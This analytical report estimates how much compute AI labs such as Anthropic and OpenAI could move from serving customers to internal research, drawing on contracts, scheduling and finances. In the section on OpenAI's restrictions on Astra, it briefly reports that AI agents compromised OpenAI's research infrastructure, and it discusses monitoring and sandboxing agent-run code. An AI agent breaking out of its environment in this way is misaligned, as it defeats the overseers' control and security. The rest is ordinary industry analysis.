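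One way around this is to let each site take many steps on its own before the sites combine their results, as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method does. With 500 steps between exchanges, each site in the example would calculate for 37 seconds and then need 6.4 seconds for the exchange, some of which could overlap with the next round. Between exchanges, the sites' versions of the model drift apart, which can make the combined model worse. Scattered serving sites could therefore contribute to a large run, but the company would have to prepare for it, and a chip at a distant site would probably add less than a nearby one.

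Google says its software can now join more than a million TPUs in one training cluster, beyond the limits of a single data-centre network. This applies to its newest training chips and network, so a company may not be able to build such a cluster from serving sites at short notice.

Running agents and small experiments across scattered sites is mostly a scheduling problem. Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster*, the listing for a 2026 conference talk, describes a system that Google designed with Anthropic to manage over a million chips in different regions as a single pool. The chips in such a pool need not work on the same job, and a central scheduler can send each job to a site with room for it.

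### Software for one family of chips

Fast AI software depends on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers on a particular kind of chip. A kernel for an Nvidia chip does not run on a TPU. Google's compiler can translate ordinary model code for either kind of eighth-generation TPU, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that code for Ironwood also runs on the new chips. But the best speed still requires kernels written by hand to fit the hardware.

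A model's design can also tie it to a particular type of chip. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who runs that chip research firm, says that DeepSeek designed the parts of its mixture-of-experts model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the model runs poorly on TPUs. He also argues that the designs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead the two companies to prefer different hardware.

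None of this hinders a company that moves its chips from customers to agents, because the chips keep running a model that its engineers have already tuned for them. It does hinder experiments, because a new design has no tuned kernels, and testing it on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips may require three versions of the code. A comparison between two ideas could also give different results on different chips, because one idea has better kernels on some of them.

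Anthropic has worked for years on running its work across different chip families. In the interview that Sozai transcribed, Rao said the company builds its own compilers and works from the chip level up so that it can use every chip family for every purpose. A company that hasn't done this would find part of a mixed fleet awkward to use for experiments. Research agents might help port code between chip families, since they can check a new kernel by comparing its output with the old one's.

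### How a switch works

The quickest way to switch chips from customers to research is to keep the same model running on them. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, stops sending customers' requests to a replica (one running copy of the model) and lets the current requests finish, which is called draining. At 25 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 40 seconds. A customer's coding agent may work for hours, but it makes many separate requests, and the company can cut it off between them. Once the replica has drained, the scheduler sends it requests from research agents.

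If the research needs another model, such as an unreleased one, the replica also has to load that model's weights, which adds seconds or minutes. For experiments and training runs, the scheduler may also have to regroup the chips. A TPU job requires a slice, which is a set of chips linked in a particular pattern. Serving typically uses many small slices, while a large experiment needs a few big ones.

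In 2024, Anthropic could regroup its TPUs only by deleting a group of machines and creating a new one. This took 10 to 15 minutes, and sometimes 30, according to ZenML's *Scaling Frontier AI Models on Google Cloud TPU Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of a talk by Google and Anthropic engineers. Later that year, the two companies developed a way to divide a group into smaller slices without deleting it. With the TPUs that went into production in early 2026, Anthropic can also join blocks of 64 chips into larger slices while the system is running.

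This cut the time to between 20 and 60 seconds, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), which reports on a related talk. In a live demonstration, Google's software formed one large slice in 41 seconds, a job that used to take 15 to 20 minutes. Recovery from a hardware failure fell from hours to between two and five minutes, which matters for big slices because one broken machine can stop the whole job.

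These times are for single slices on Google's chips. A company could drain and regroup many slices at once, so moving most of a fleet to agents might take minutes, and moving it to experiments perhaps a few hours. These are estimates, and the slower parts would probably be steps the demonstrations leave out, such as copying research data to serving sites and finding out which jobs fail there.

### Anthropic's scheduler and orchestration layer

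Anthropic already has much of what it would need to switch chips from serving customers to research. It has a fixed number of TPUs and wrote its own scheduler to divide them. According to ZenML, the scheduler ranks jobs by priority, places each one where it has the links it needs, and selects which jobs to evict when a group of chips changes from inference to research or back. Anthropic could potentially redirect these chips by giving research jobs a higher priority than customers' requests.

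Forlini reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing describes a broader system, a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work across Trainium, TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. According to the filing, the layer took years of investment to build. Rao said Anthropic uses it to give each generation of chip the work that suits it best.

If the company already sends each job to the most suitable chip, the chips that serve customers will tend to be the ones worst at research. Moving them would add less to experiments and training than you would expect from their number, though agents would lose little or nothing by running on them. An R&D multiplier of 1.4 in rated capacity could therefore mean noticeably less than 1.4 times as many useful experiments.

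### Keeping research apart

Research code is riskier to run than a chatbot. Agents write programs that nobody has reviewed, and a mistake in one could damage other jobs on the same machines or affect outside systems. The company would have to sandbox these programs and control what they can connect to. It would also have to clear customers' data from the caches before researchers use the chips, and isolate research jobs from the workloads of any customers it still serves.

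Running unreleased models on redirected chips would also spread their weights across many more sites, most of which belong to cloud companies. The system that Google designed with Anthropic includes hardware-protected areas that hide the weights from the cloud provider and its administrators. At sites without such protection, the AI company can either run only models it has already released or accept a greater risk of theft. A cautious company might therefore use part of its serving fleet only for agents that run on released models, even if the chips could do much more.

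## Have labs moved compute between uses before?

AI companies have moved chips between uses several times, but good numbers exist for only one of these moves, which OpenAI made between research uses in August 2026. When OpenAI moved chips between research and customers at short notice, it took them from research to serve customers, the opposite of redirecting the inference fleet to internal research.

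### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used to run code during training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

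On 7 August, OpenAI tightened the rules again, requiring researchers to run Astra, a then unreleased model, in higher-security environments. It had early evidence that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

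The size of the move can be calculated from these percentages. Let *A* be Astra's allocation before 7 August and *O* the allocation of all other models. The other models gained 0.172*O*, which equals 85% of Astra's loss of 0.592*A*, so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra therefore went from about a quarter of the chips to about a tenth in a week. Roughly 13% of all the chips switched from Astra to other models, and the total fell by only about 2%.

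So compute can move very quickly within research when other experiments are ready to run. The July shutdown turned out differently because it affected a service that many experiments shared, and researchers could not switch to another model if its training needed the same service. A company redirecting its serving fleet could have the same problem if the new research jobs all relied on one overloaded or insecure system.

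Some of the August increase may not have been substitution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July shutdown, the company checked its research workloads one by one before letting them resume. If work on other models resumed in the week after 7 August, those models would have gained chips even without the new rules for Astra. OpenAI calls the pattern only "consistent with substitution" and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the chips.

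None of the chips came from serving customers. They ran reinforcement learning for OpenAI both before and after the change, so the company didn't have to turn away requests or lose revenue. The restriction cut work on Astra by more than half but hardly reduced the compute going to reinforcement learning overall. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the figures as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

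The episode also suggests that a redirected fleet would probably need to spend some of its compute on monitoring. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. At that rate, a company would need 20 chips for monitoring for every 100 that run research agents, so about a sixth of the redirected fleet would be monitoring rather than doing research.

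### Launches that took chips from research

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that became popular so quickly that the company ran short of chips. Brockman said the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes these remarks. The Star's *Sam Altman's cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025) traces Brockman's comments on such trade-offs to a video that OpenAI posted on 17 December 2025.

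OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar account in an interview transcribed on the website BestHub. OpenAI had no idle chips, so it moved compute away from research, delayed some features and limited how much people could use the product.

Neither Brockman nor Altman said how many chips moved or when they went back to research. But even a small move could have helped customers a lot. If OpenAI's chips were split as its spending was in 2024, with 26% for customers and 74% for R&D, moving a tenth of the research chips would have raised serving capacity by 28%. Moving a tenth of the serving chips to research would have raised research capacity by only 3.5%.

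### Closing products and rationing customers

OpenAI has also shut down video generation, which used a lot of compute. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman why the company had done this and was turning towards business and coding. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of an interview with Brockman, says that a hard limit on compute forced OpenAI to rank its products and merge some of them.

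This is perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to taking chips from customers for research. But the priorities in that summary include a personal assistant and an agent for office work as well as the next base model, so the chips used for video may have gone to serving other customers. OpenAI has not published where they went.

In 2026, Anthropic limited how much its customers could use without shutting anything down. The peak-hour rule mentioned earlier applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both Europe and America are at work. Alderson writes that Anthropic dropped the restrictions after it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May. Anthropic solved the shortage by adding chips, and there is no sign that it moved many over from research.

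Research had most of Anthropic's compute at the time. To put subscribers first, Anthropic could have moved some research chips to them during those six hours, but it apparently chose to move none, or too few to avoid the limits. This suggests that a company can put research ahead of customers without an announcement or a sudden switch, by letting demand grow faster than the serving fleet.

### SpaceX's projects and its tenants

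SpaceX has moved more chips than any other company in these examples, and it moved them away from its own AI work. The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* describes the Colossus data centres as built to train Grok. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, dates SpaceX's first rental deal with Anthropic to 6 May 2026. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, a 300-megawatt site.

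Many of those chips were underused. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says that SpaceX's AI division used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. Several executives suggested renting out the rest, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached the company in April 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres, partly because of communication delays between them. The chips were therefore much easier to give up than a heavily used fleet would have been.

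Later, projects that were still running also came under pressure. In August, Musk briefly renamed a group chat for the division's engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", as also reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). According to IT之家, Musk made some engineers justify their chip use every week and warned that people could lose their jobs for wasting chips.

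SpaceX closed its AI girlfriend project in September. During the autumn it moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok as an office worker, and in November it broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. The chip rentals don't fully explain these cuts. Digital Optimus had fallen short of Musk's expectations, and the Tesla engineers on it went to work on Grok's core model and coding ability. SpaceX seems to have been renting out chips while concentrating its remaining effort on the work it thought most important.

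### Subletting spare servers

In December 2026, brokers said some AI developers had more compute than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) adds that one well-known startup was reselling compute even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out chips whenever they weren't training new models.

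A company with spare chips could redirect them to its own researchers. If it sublets them instead, it presumably values the rent at current prices more than the extra research, perhaps because it lacks experiments worth running or needs the money.

I would not extend this to OpenAI or Anthropic on the evidence of a few unnamed startups.

The evidence on demand is mixed too. McKay notes that the price of multi-year rentals has fallen considerably, while several published rental price indices have held fairly steady. Those indices mostly cover specialist cloud companies, and the trend could be different at the largest clouds.

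Reports about Anthropic also conflict. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, says Anthropic was returning chips in late November, but McKay says it had recently taken on spare capacity from SpaceX. Both could be true if Anthropic was replacing expensive chips with cheaper ones, in which case the returns are weak evidence of how much compute it wanted for research.

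### Research at night

The clearest case is DeepSeek, which moves chips from serving customers to research every night. For American companies, there is little evidence beyond an anonymous report that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. A contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT, and wanted to see graphs of their load, but no leading American developer has published one.

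AI labs often complain of chip shortages, so they probably don't leave many chips idle every night. But worldwide demand and discounted customer work may leave them few quiet hours to fill, so we don't know how much research already runs on the chips that serve customers. The more there is, the less a full redirection would add, because research would already be using part of the fleet for part of the day.

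### Do research and serving budgets trade freely?

A reader replied to the ChinaTalk contributor that top labs cannot so easily switch compute between research and inference. The reader said each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully busy. This sounds plausible for an ordinary week, but it is weak evidence because the reader offers no documents or figures.

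OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has also suggested that the company protects its research. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, he says that long-term, foundational research accounts for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's even split for 2025, unless the split had changed or Chen was using a broad definition of research. He was also responding to criticism that OpenAI had neglected such research.

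Fixed budgets did not stop OpenAI from taking research chips for its image launch. Teams probably cannot trade compute with the serving side themselves, but senior managers can override the budgets when they think the need is urgent. A full redirection would be an override of this kind. The reader's description of full queues suggests that research teams could start using extra chips quickly, although the experiments at the back of a queue are probably worth less than those at the front.

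Over longer periods, companies change the balance between serving customers and other uses by deciding how to allocate new chips. OpenAI's annual compute spending rose by $9.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to serving customers. Anthropic's rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but about a fifth of that increase went to serving customers. Neither company had to reassign existing chips to make these large changes in its split.

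### How large a full switch would be

SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google are the largest documented shift. Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of about 251,000 H100s, or 18% of the roughly 1.4 million in SpaceX's two main data centres in mid-2026. Alderson reported on 8 June that Anthropic had already lifted its usage limits, so the new capacity was helping customers within five weeks of the deal. Google's rental began in October and covers the equivalent of about another 280,000 H100s. The two rentals together make up nearly 40% of the mid-2026 total, spread over five months.

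If half of OpenAI's chips served customers at the end of 2025, switching that half to research would have moved about 870,000 H100e, or three and a half times Colossus 1. Anthropic's serving fleet could exceed a million H100e by the end of 2026, about four times Colossus 1. Unlike much of Colossus, those chips would be serving paying customers when the switch began.

OpenAI's August shift was faster but probably much smaller. If, for illustration, the reinforcement learning it analysed used half of its R&D compute, and R&D used half of all its compute, the 13% of that reinforcement learning compute that changed use in a week would be about 3% of the company's total. Moving the half that serves customers would be about 15 times as large.

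## What do cloud and customer contracts allow?

Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, so a redirection depends partly on what the cloud companies have agreed to. A developer has the most freedom with chips it rents and runs itself, and much less where a cloud company runs the developer's models for the cloud company's own customers. A lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, uses whatever chips its parent gives it.

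Customer contracts rarely promise a fixed amount of compute. They probably affect how much a redirection costs more than whether it can happen.

### Chips that a developer rents and runs

A company that rents computing capacity in bulk gets a set amount for a set time and normally decides what to run on it. Cloud companies forbid some uses, such as attacks on other computers, and often restrict the resale of raw capacity. Ordinary research breaks neither rule, although research agents that broke into outside systems would violate the ban on attacks.

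Anthropic must also pay its main suppliers at least $44.9 billion (Microsoft), $110 billion (Amazon) and $121.3 billion (Google), even if the chips sit idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The suppliers would still be owed these minimums if Anthropic turned customers away.

Most of this money is for chips that Anthropic doesn't have yet and so can't yet redirect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's amended share-sale filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Anthropic expects to pay only $69.8 billion of that, or 8%, in the year after September 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

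### The SpaceX contract

Among Anthropic's large suppliers, SpaceX could take its chips back soonest. Under the terms SpaceX first disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from SpaceX's share-sale filing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title.

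Musk wrote that the short notice period in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic was "our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) quotes SpaceX telling investors that the deal allowed "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". In June, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, the company could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models.

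The two companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest exit.

| Terms as of | Monthly fee at full capacity | Most that Anthropic would pay | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | No initial period mentioned |
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | After three months |
| Late September 2026 | Not reported | $84.5 billion | Most of the deal cancellable, start date not reported |
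| October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | From January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

The September figure comes from a Reuters report, which 龙 summarises in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The October terms still stood on 10 November, when TMTPost repeated them in *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

Under these terms, SpaceX cannot take back the chips covered by one agreement before early April 2027, or those covered by the other before the end of May. If Anthropic had started a redirection in early December 2026, it could have counted on the first group of chips for about four months and the second for nearly six. If it started one in the summer of 2027, it could count on the chips for only 90 days.

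SpaceX might well want its chips back for Grok if it saw Anthropic pulling ahead, but it would give up a lot of money. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion.

The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the chips covered by the contract mainly to serve Claude's subscribers, as its head of compute, Tom Brown, had announced. None of the reported contract terms reserves the chips for customers, so Anthropic could presumably switch them to research.

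Their share of Anthropic's fleet is harder to estimate. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX's rent would come to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, so the share of chips is probably much lower than the share of spending.

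The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, about 105,000 more than Colossus 1 holds. If the extra chips were all GB200s, Anthropic was paying roughly $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of $1.95 for what it paid in late 2024.

Anthropic would struggle to replace these chips quickly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion (*The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, 2026). The estimate includes duplicate capacity, reconfiguring systems and the cost of slower service. The monthly fee has since risen to about 2.5 times what it was, so the cost today is probably higher.

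### What other suppliers can do

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's chips, invest in the company, use its models and compete with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that they also resell its models. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini) and may learn things about its business that help them compete.

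A supplier can't easily take back chips it has already delivered on a multi-year contract, because it would break the contract and lose years of rent. It could more easily delay the next delivery or refuse to sign the next contract. This matters more the longer the redirection lasts. A company that redirects its serving chips for six weeks can use the ones it already has. But if its fleet grows fourfold in a year, three-quarters of the chips it will have at the end of that year have yet to arrive, and a supplier that objects to the redirection could delay some of them.

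Suppliers can also use funding to discourage redirection without forbidding it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A long redirection would lower revenue, so Anthropic could miss such targets and lose money it needs for more chips.

Some future capacity may never arrive, whatever Anthropic does with its fleet. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments either can be terminated or depends on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier finding a lender. If the cloud company Lambda fails to secure the lease on a site, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, but this evidently excludes most of SpaceX's rent, which would come to about $37 billion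 over a full year. The $4.3 billion figure therefore greatly understates how much of Anthropic's near-term supply another company could end.

Anthropic hopes to depend less on its competitors through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them, though Forlini describes the plan as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic intends the leased chips to replace the short-term compute it now buys when demand is high.

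A five-year lease from a company that doesn't train models should be much safer for Anthropic than a SpaceX contract with a 90-day exit. The operator would have less reason to want the chips back, and Anthropic would have more control over which workloads run alongside each other. But these leases won't help much with a redirection in early 2027, because Anthropic only began signing them around the end of September 2026, and SpaceX may be able to end its contract before much of the new capacity opens.

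### Chips that cloud companies run for their own customers

In third-party hosting, unlike a rental, a business that already uses Amazon's cloud sends its request to Amazon, whose machines run a copy of Claude and return the answer. Amazon bills the business. Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, pays Amazon for the compute and gives it a share of the proceeds.

Where Amazon sells Claude through its cloud, Anthropic may be unable to move the chips to research, because Amazon has made its own promises to the customers who use them. Even if Anthropic could stop those sales, Amazon might use the chips to run another model.

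Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's hosted sales from the money that cloud companies receive. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales, which is the revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A margin of 40% to 80% would give the cloud companies 20% to 40% of the revenue. They received $360 million in 2025, which implies hosted sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, out of total revenue of $4.5 billion. Research used most of Anthropic's compute that year, so hosting took only about 10% of the total. The same share of the year-end fleet would be roughly 120,000 H100e.

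Hosting may have grown since. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Some of what Anthropic sells through marketplaces could run on chips it controls, so 48% is better read as an upper limit on hosting's share of revenue. If all those sales ran on hosted chips, and used chips in proportion to revenue, hosting would use 13% of Anthropic's compute. The R&D multiplier from moving the rest of the serving fleet would then be about 1.2, compared with 1.3 if hosting uses a quarter of the serving chips.

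OpenAI has even less claim to the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the compute and OpenAI received 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI reports that since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives any share of revenue from the models Microsoft hosts. Those chips could have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet at the end of 2025, or about 435,000 H100e. OpenAI could use them for research only if Microsoft agreed to rent them out, which would be an ordinary purchase of more compute.

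Under the new terms, businesses that OpenAI turned away could move to the copies of its models that Microsoft runs, if Microsoft had room for them. They would be less likely to lose access altogether, but OpenAI would earn nothing from those who moved. Anthropic would still earn money from customers who switched to Claude on Amazon's cloud, though it would have to pay for the chips that served them.

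### Labs inside a parent company

Google DeepMind needs Alphabet's consent to use more chips, but not a cloud company's. Alphabet can give DeepMind chips from elsewhere in Google, so a redirection could involve more chips than DeepMind's own serving fleet contains. By Epoch AI's central estimates, DeepMind had less than half of Google's working chips at the end of 2025, so Alphabet could in principle move more to it from advertising, video or the cloud business.

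Google's cloud contracts make it harder to move chips from customers to internal research. Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion with Google, and Google has presumably committed to deliver the capacity. Google could hold back capacity that it hasn't yet promised to anyone, but taking chips from an existing customer would risk a lawsuit and frighten other cloud customers. In an extreme AI race, it might take them anyway.

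SpaceX has kept more freedom to reclaim rented chips. Besides renting chips to Anthropic, it rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that either side can end the Google deal with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. SpaceX could therefore recover the chips Google rents by about the end of March 2027 and all of those Anthropic rents by the end of May, and use them for Grok. This would also redirect chips from customers to research, but most of the people losing service would be Anthropic's customers.

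Meta has no comparable cloud business, so moving chips to internal AI research would mainly create a conflict between its AI lab and its advertising teams. Management could settle that without asking anyone outside the company.

### What customers can demand

Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic may not be able to drop them as easily, because a contract can let one side leave without giving the other the same right.

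A customer who pays by use has usually bought access rather than a particular amount of compute. The provider limits how many requests or tokens the customer may send per minute, and standard terms commonly let the provider change this rate limit. A company could therefore free many chips by lowering everyone's limits without ending any contracts. Anthropic did something similar to subscribers with its peak-hour rule. Customers with reserved capacity have a much stronger claim, because they pay for a fixed amount of output whether they use it or not.

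Many business contracts also include a service-level agreement, which usually promises that the service will be available for a minimum share of each month. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. On a scale common in cloud contracts, a customer gets back 10% of the month's bill if availability falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and the whole bill if it falls below 95%.

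These penalties do little to protect customers from a redirection. If a provider switches the service off for a month, the customer gets the month free, but it would have paid little or nothing anyway, since it couldn't use the service. The refund is usually a credit against later bills, which is worthless if the service never returns. If the provider only lowers rate limits, it may owe nothing, because many agreements count only failures on the provider's side and treat requests over the limit as the customer's fault.

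A deliberate shutdown could lead to larger claims. Standard agreements often make credits the only remedy for an outage, but a customer could argue that a provider who stops serving on purpose has abandoned the contract. Such contracts commonly cap damages at the customer's fees for the previous year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so if enterprise customers supplied 80% of it throughout, these caps would allow total claims of more than $26 billion. The real sum would probably be far lower, because customers would have to prove their losses and many could switch to a competitor within days.

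Withdrawing a model is slower if the company follows its usual practice. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. But a company can free up chips by serving less of a model while keeping it on sale, so this promise would delay a redirection only if the company wanted to stop serving the model entirely.

Customers with firm commitments make up a small part of Anthropic's business. As of June 2026, customers had agreed to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Delivered evenly over two years, these services would make up about 8% of revenue at that pace. Anthropic gives discounts in exchange for commitments, so honouring all of these contracts on that schedule would take a slightly larger share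 of its serving fleet, perhaps a tenth. This share may rise, because Anthropic has been trying to move more customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending.

Anthropic would also have time to bargain individually with its biggest customers, and could offer each one reserved capacity or a refund, since only about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each over the previous year. It could hardly do the same for the more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000.

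Government agencies, hospitals and operators of power or transport networks may have negotiated stronger terms, such as reserved capacity or help with moving to another provider. Agencies often use models through isolated data centres that cloud companies run for governments, so some of this work runs on third-party hosting. A sensible company would exempt safety-critical customers even if their contracts didn't require it, because a sudden loss of service could injure people and a government might respond with an order that overrides the company's contracts. The share of capacity these customers use is not public, but I expect it to be small.

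### How much could move, and how soon

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how its serving fleet divides between these groups. The table assumes that chips are spread in proportion to revenue, serving takes 27% of Anthropic's compute, hosting accounts for 25% to 48% of the serving fleet, and all hosted sales go to enterprise customers.

| Customers | Share of serving fleet | Share of all Anthropic's compute | How soon Anthropic could move the chips |
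|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers and others outside the enterprise group | 20% | 5% | A day, by cutting usage limits |
| Enterprise customers served directly | 32–55% | 9–15% | Partly in a day, mostly within a quarter |
| Customers of cloud companies | 25–48% | 7–13% | Only with the cloud company's consent |

The first group could be larger than the table suggests, because free users take up chips but bring in no revenue. Moving that group's chips alone would multiply Anthropic's R&D compute by about 1.07. Also moving the chips that serve its direct enterprise customers would raise the multiplier to between 1.2 and 1.3. In three months, Anthropic could give 60 days' notice, settle with the largest customers and set aside capacity for those with firm contracts. It could move nearly all of these chips in a day if it were willing to face the lawsuits.

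OpenAI could move a larger share without anyone's permission, because its own fleet probably includes no hosted chips. Consumers make up an estimated 50% to 60% of its business, according to Rolfes. If they also use that share of its serving chips, and serving still takes half of its compute as in 2025, OpenAI could free 25% to 30% of all its compute in a day by tightening limits on ChatGPT. That would multiply its R&D compute by 1.5 to 1.6. Moving most of the remaining serving chips over the following quarter would bring R&D compute to nearly twice its original level.

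## Could a lab afford to stop serving customers?

Anthropic could comfortably go three months without revenue. A year without revenue would use up about two-thirds of its cash, and the rest would last only a few more months. Customers pay Anthropic several times the cost of the chips that serve them, so it would have to consider research extremely valuable to give up that income.

### Anthropic's runway

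In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, Rijo reports, so its operating costs were $17.5 billion. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh. With no revenue, this money would cover operating costs at that level for seven and a half quarters.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher figure for September, $146.6 billion of liquidity, but this includes a credit line. A lender might well refuse to lend to a company that had just given up its revenue, so the June figure is safer to use.

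Some of the $17.5 billion in costs was not paid in cash, including $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations and about $1 billion of stock-based pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion excluding these items, which implies costs of $14.5 billion. At that rate, the cash would last nine quarters.

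But Anthropic's compute bill is about to rise steeply. It must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 under contracts it has already signed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.9 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter. Another $380.9 billion is due between the end of that year and the end of 2030, an average of $29.3 billion a quarter. Its other cash costs were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter.

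| Assumptions, starting with $131.7 billion | Quarters without revenue |
|---|---|
| Costs stay at $17.5 billion | 7.5 |
| Costs stay at $14.5 billion, leaving out non-cash charges | 9 |
| Signed compute contracts plus $4.6 billion a quarter | About 5 |
| The same, but sales through cloud companies continue | 6–7 |
| Signed contracts, no sales, but the planned share sale succeeds | About 7 |

The third row is the best estimate for a full shutdown. It could be slightly too high, because the $70.7 billion seems to leave out rent that Anthropic could avoid by giving SpaceX notice. Keeping those chips until September 2027 might add $12 billion to $19 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because payments after the first year will probably rise gradually instead of reaching their average immediately. Anthropic could cancel some later contracts, but then it would lose chips it wanted for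 research.

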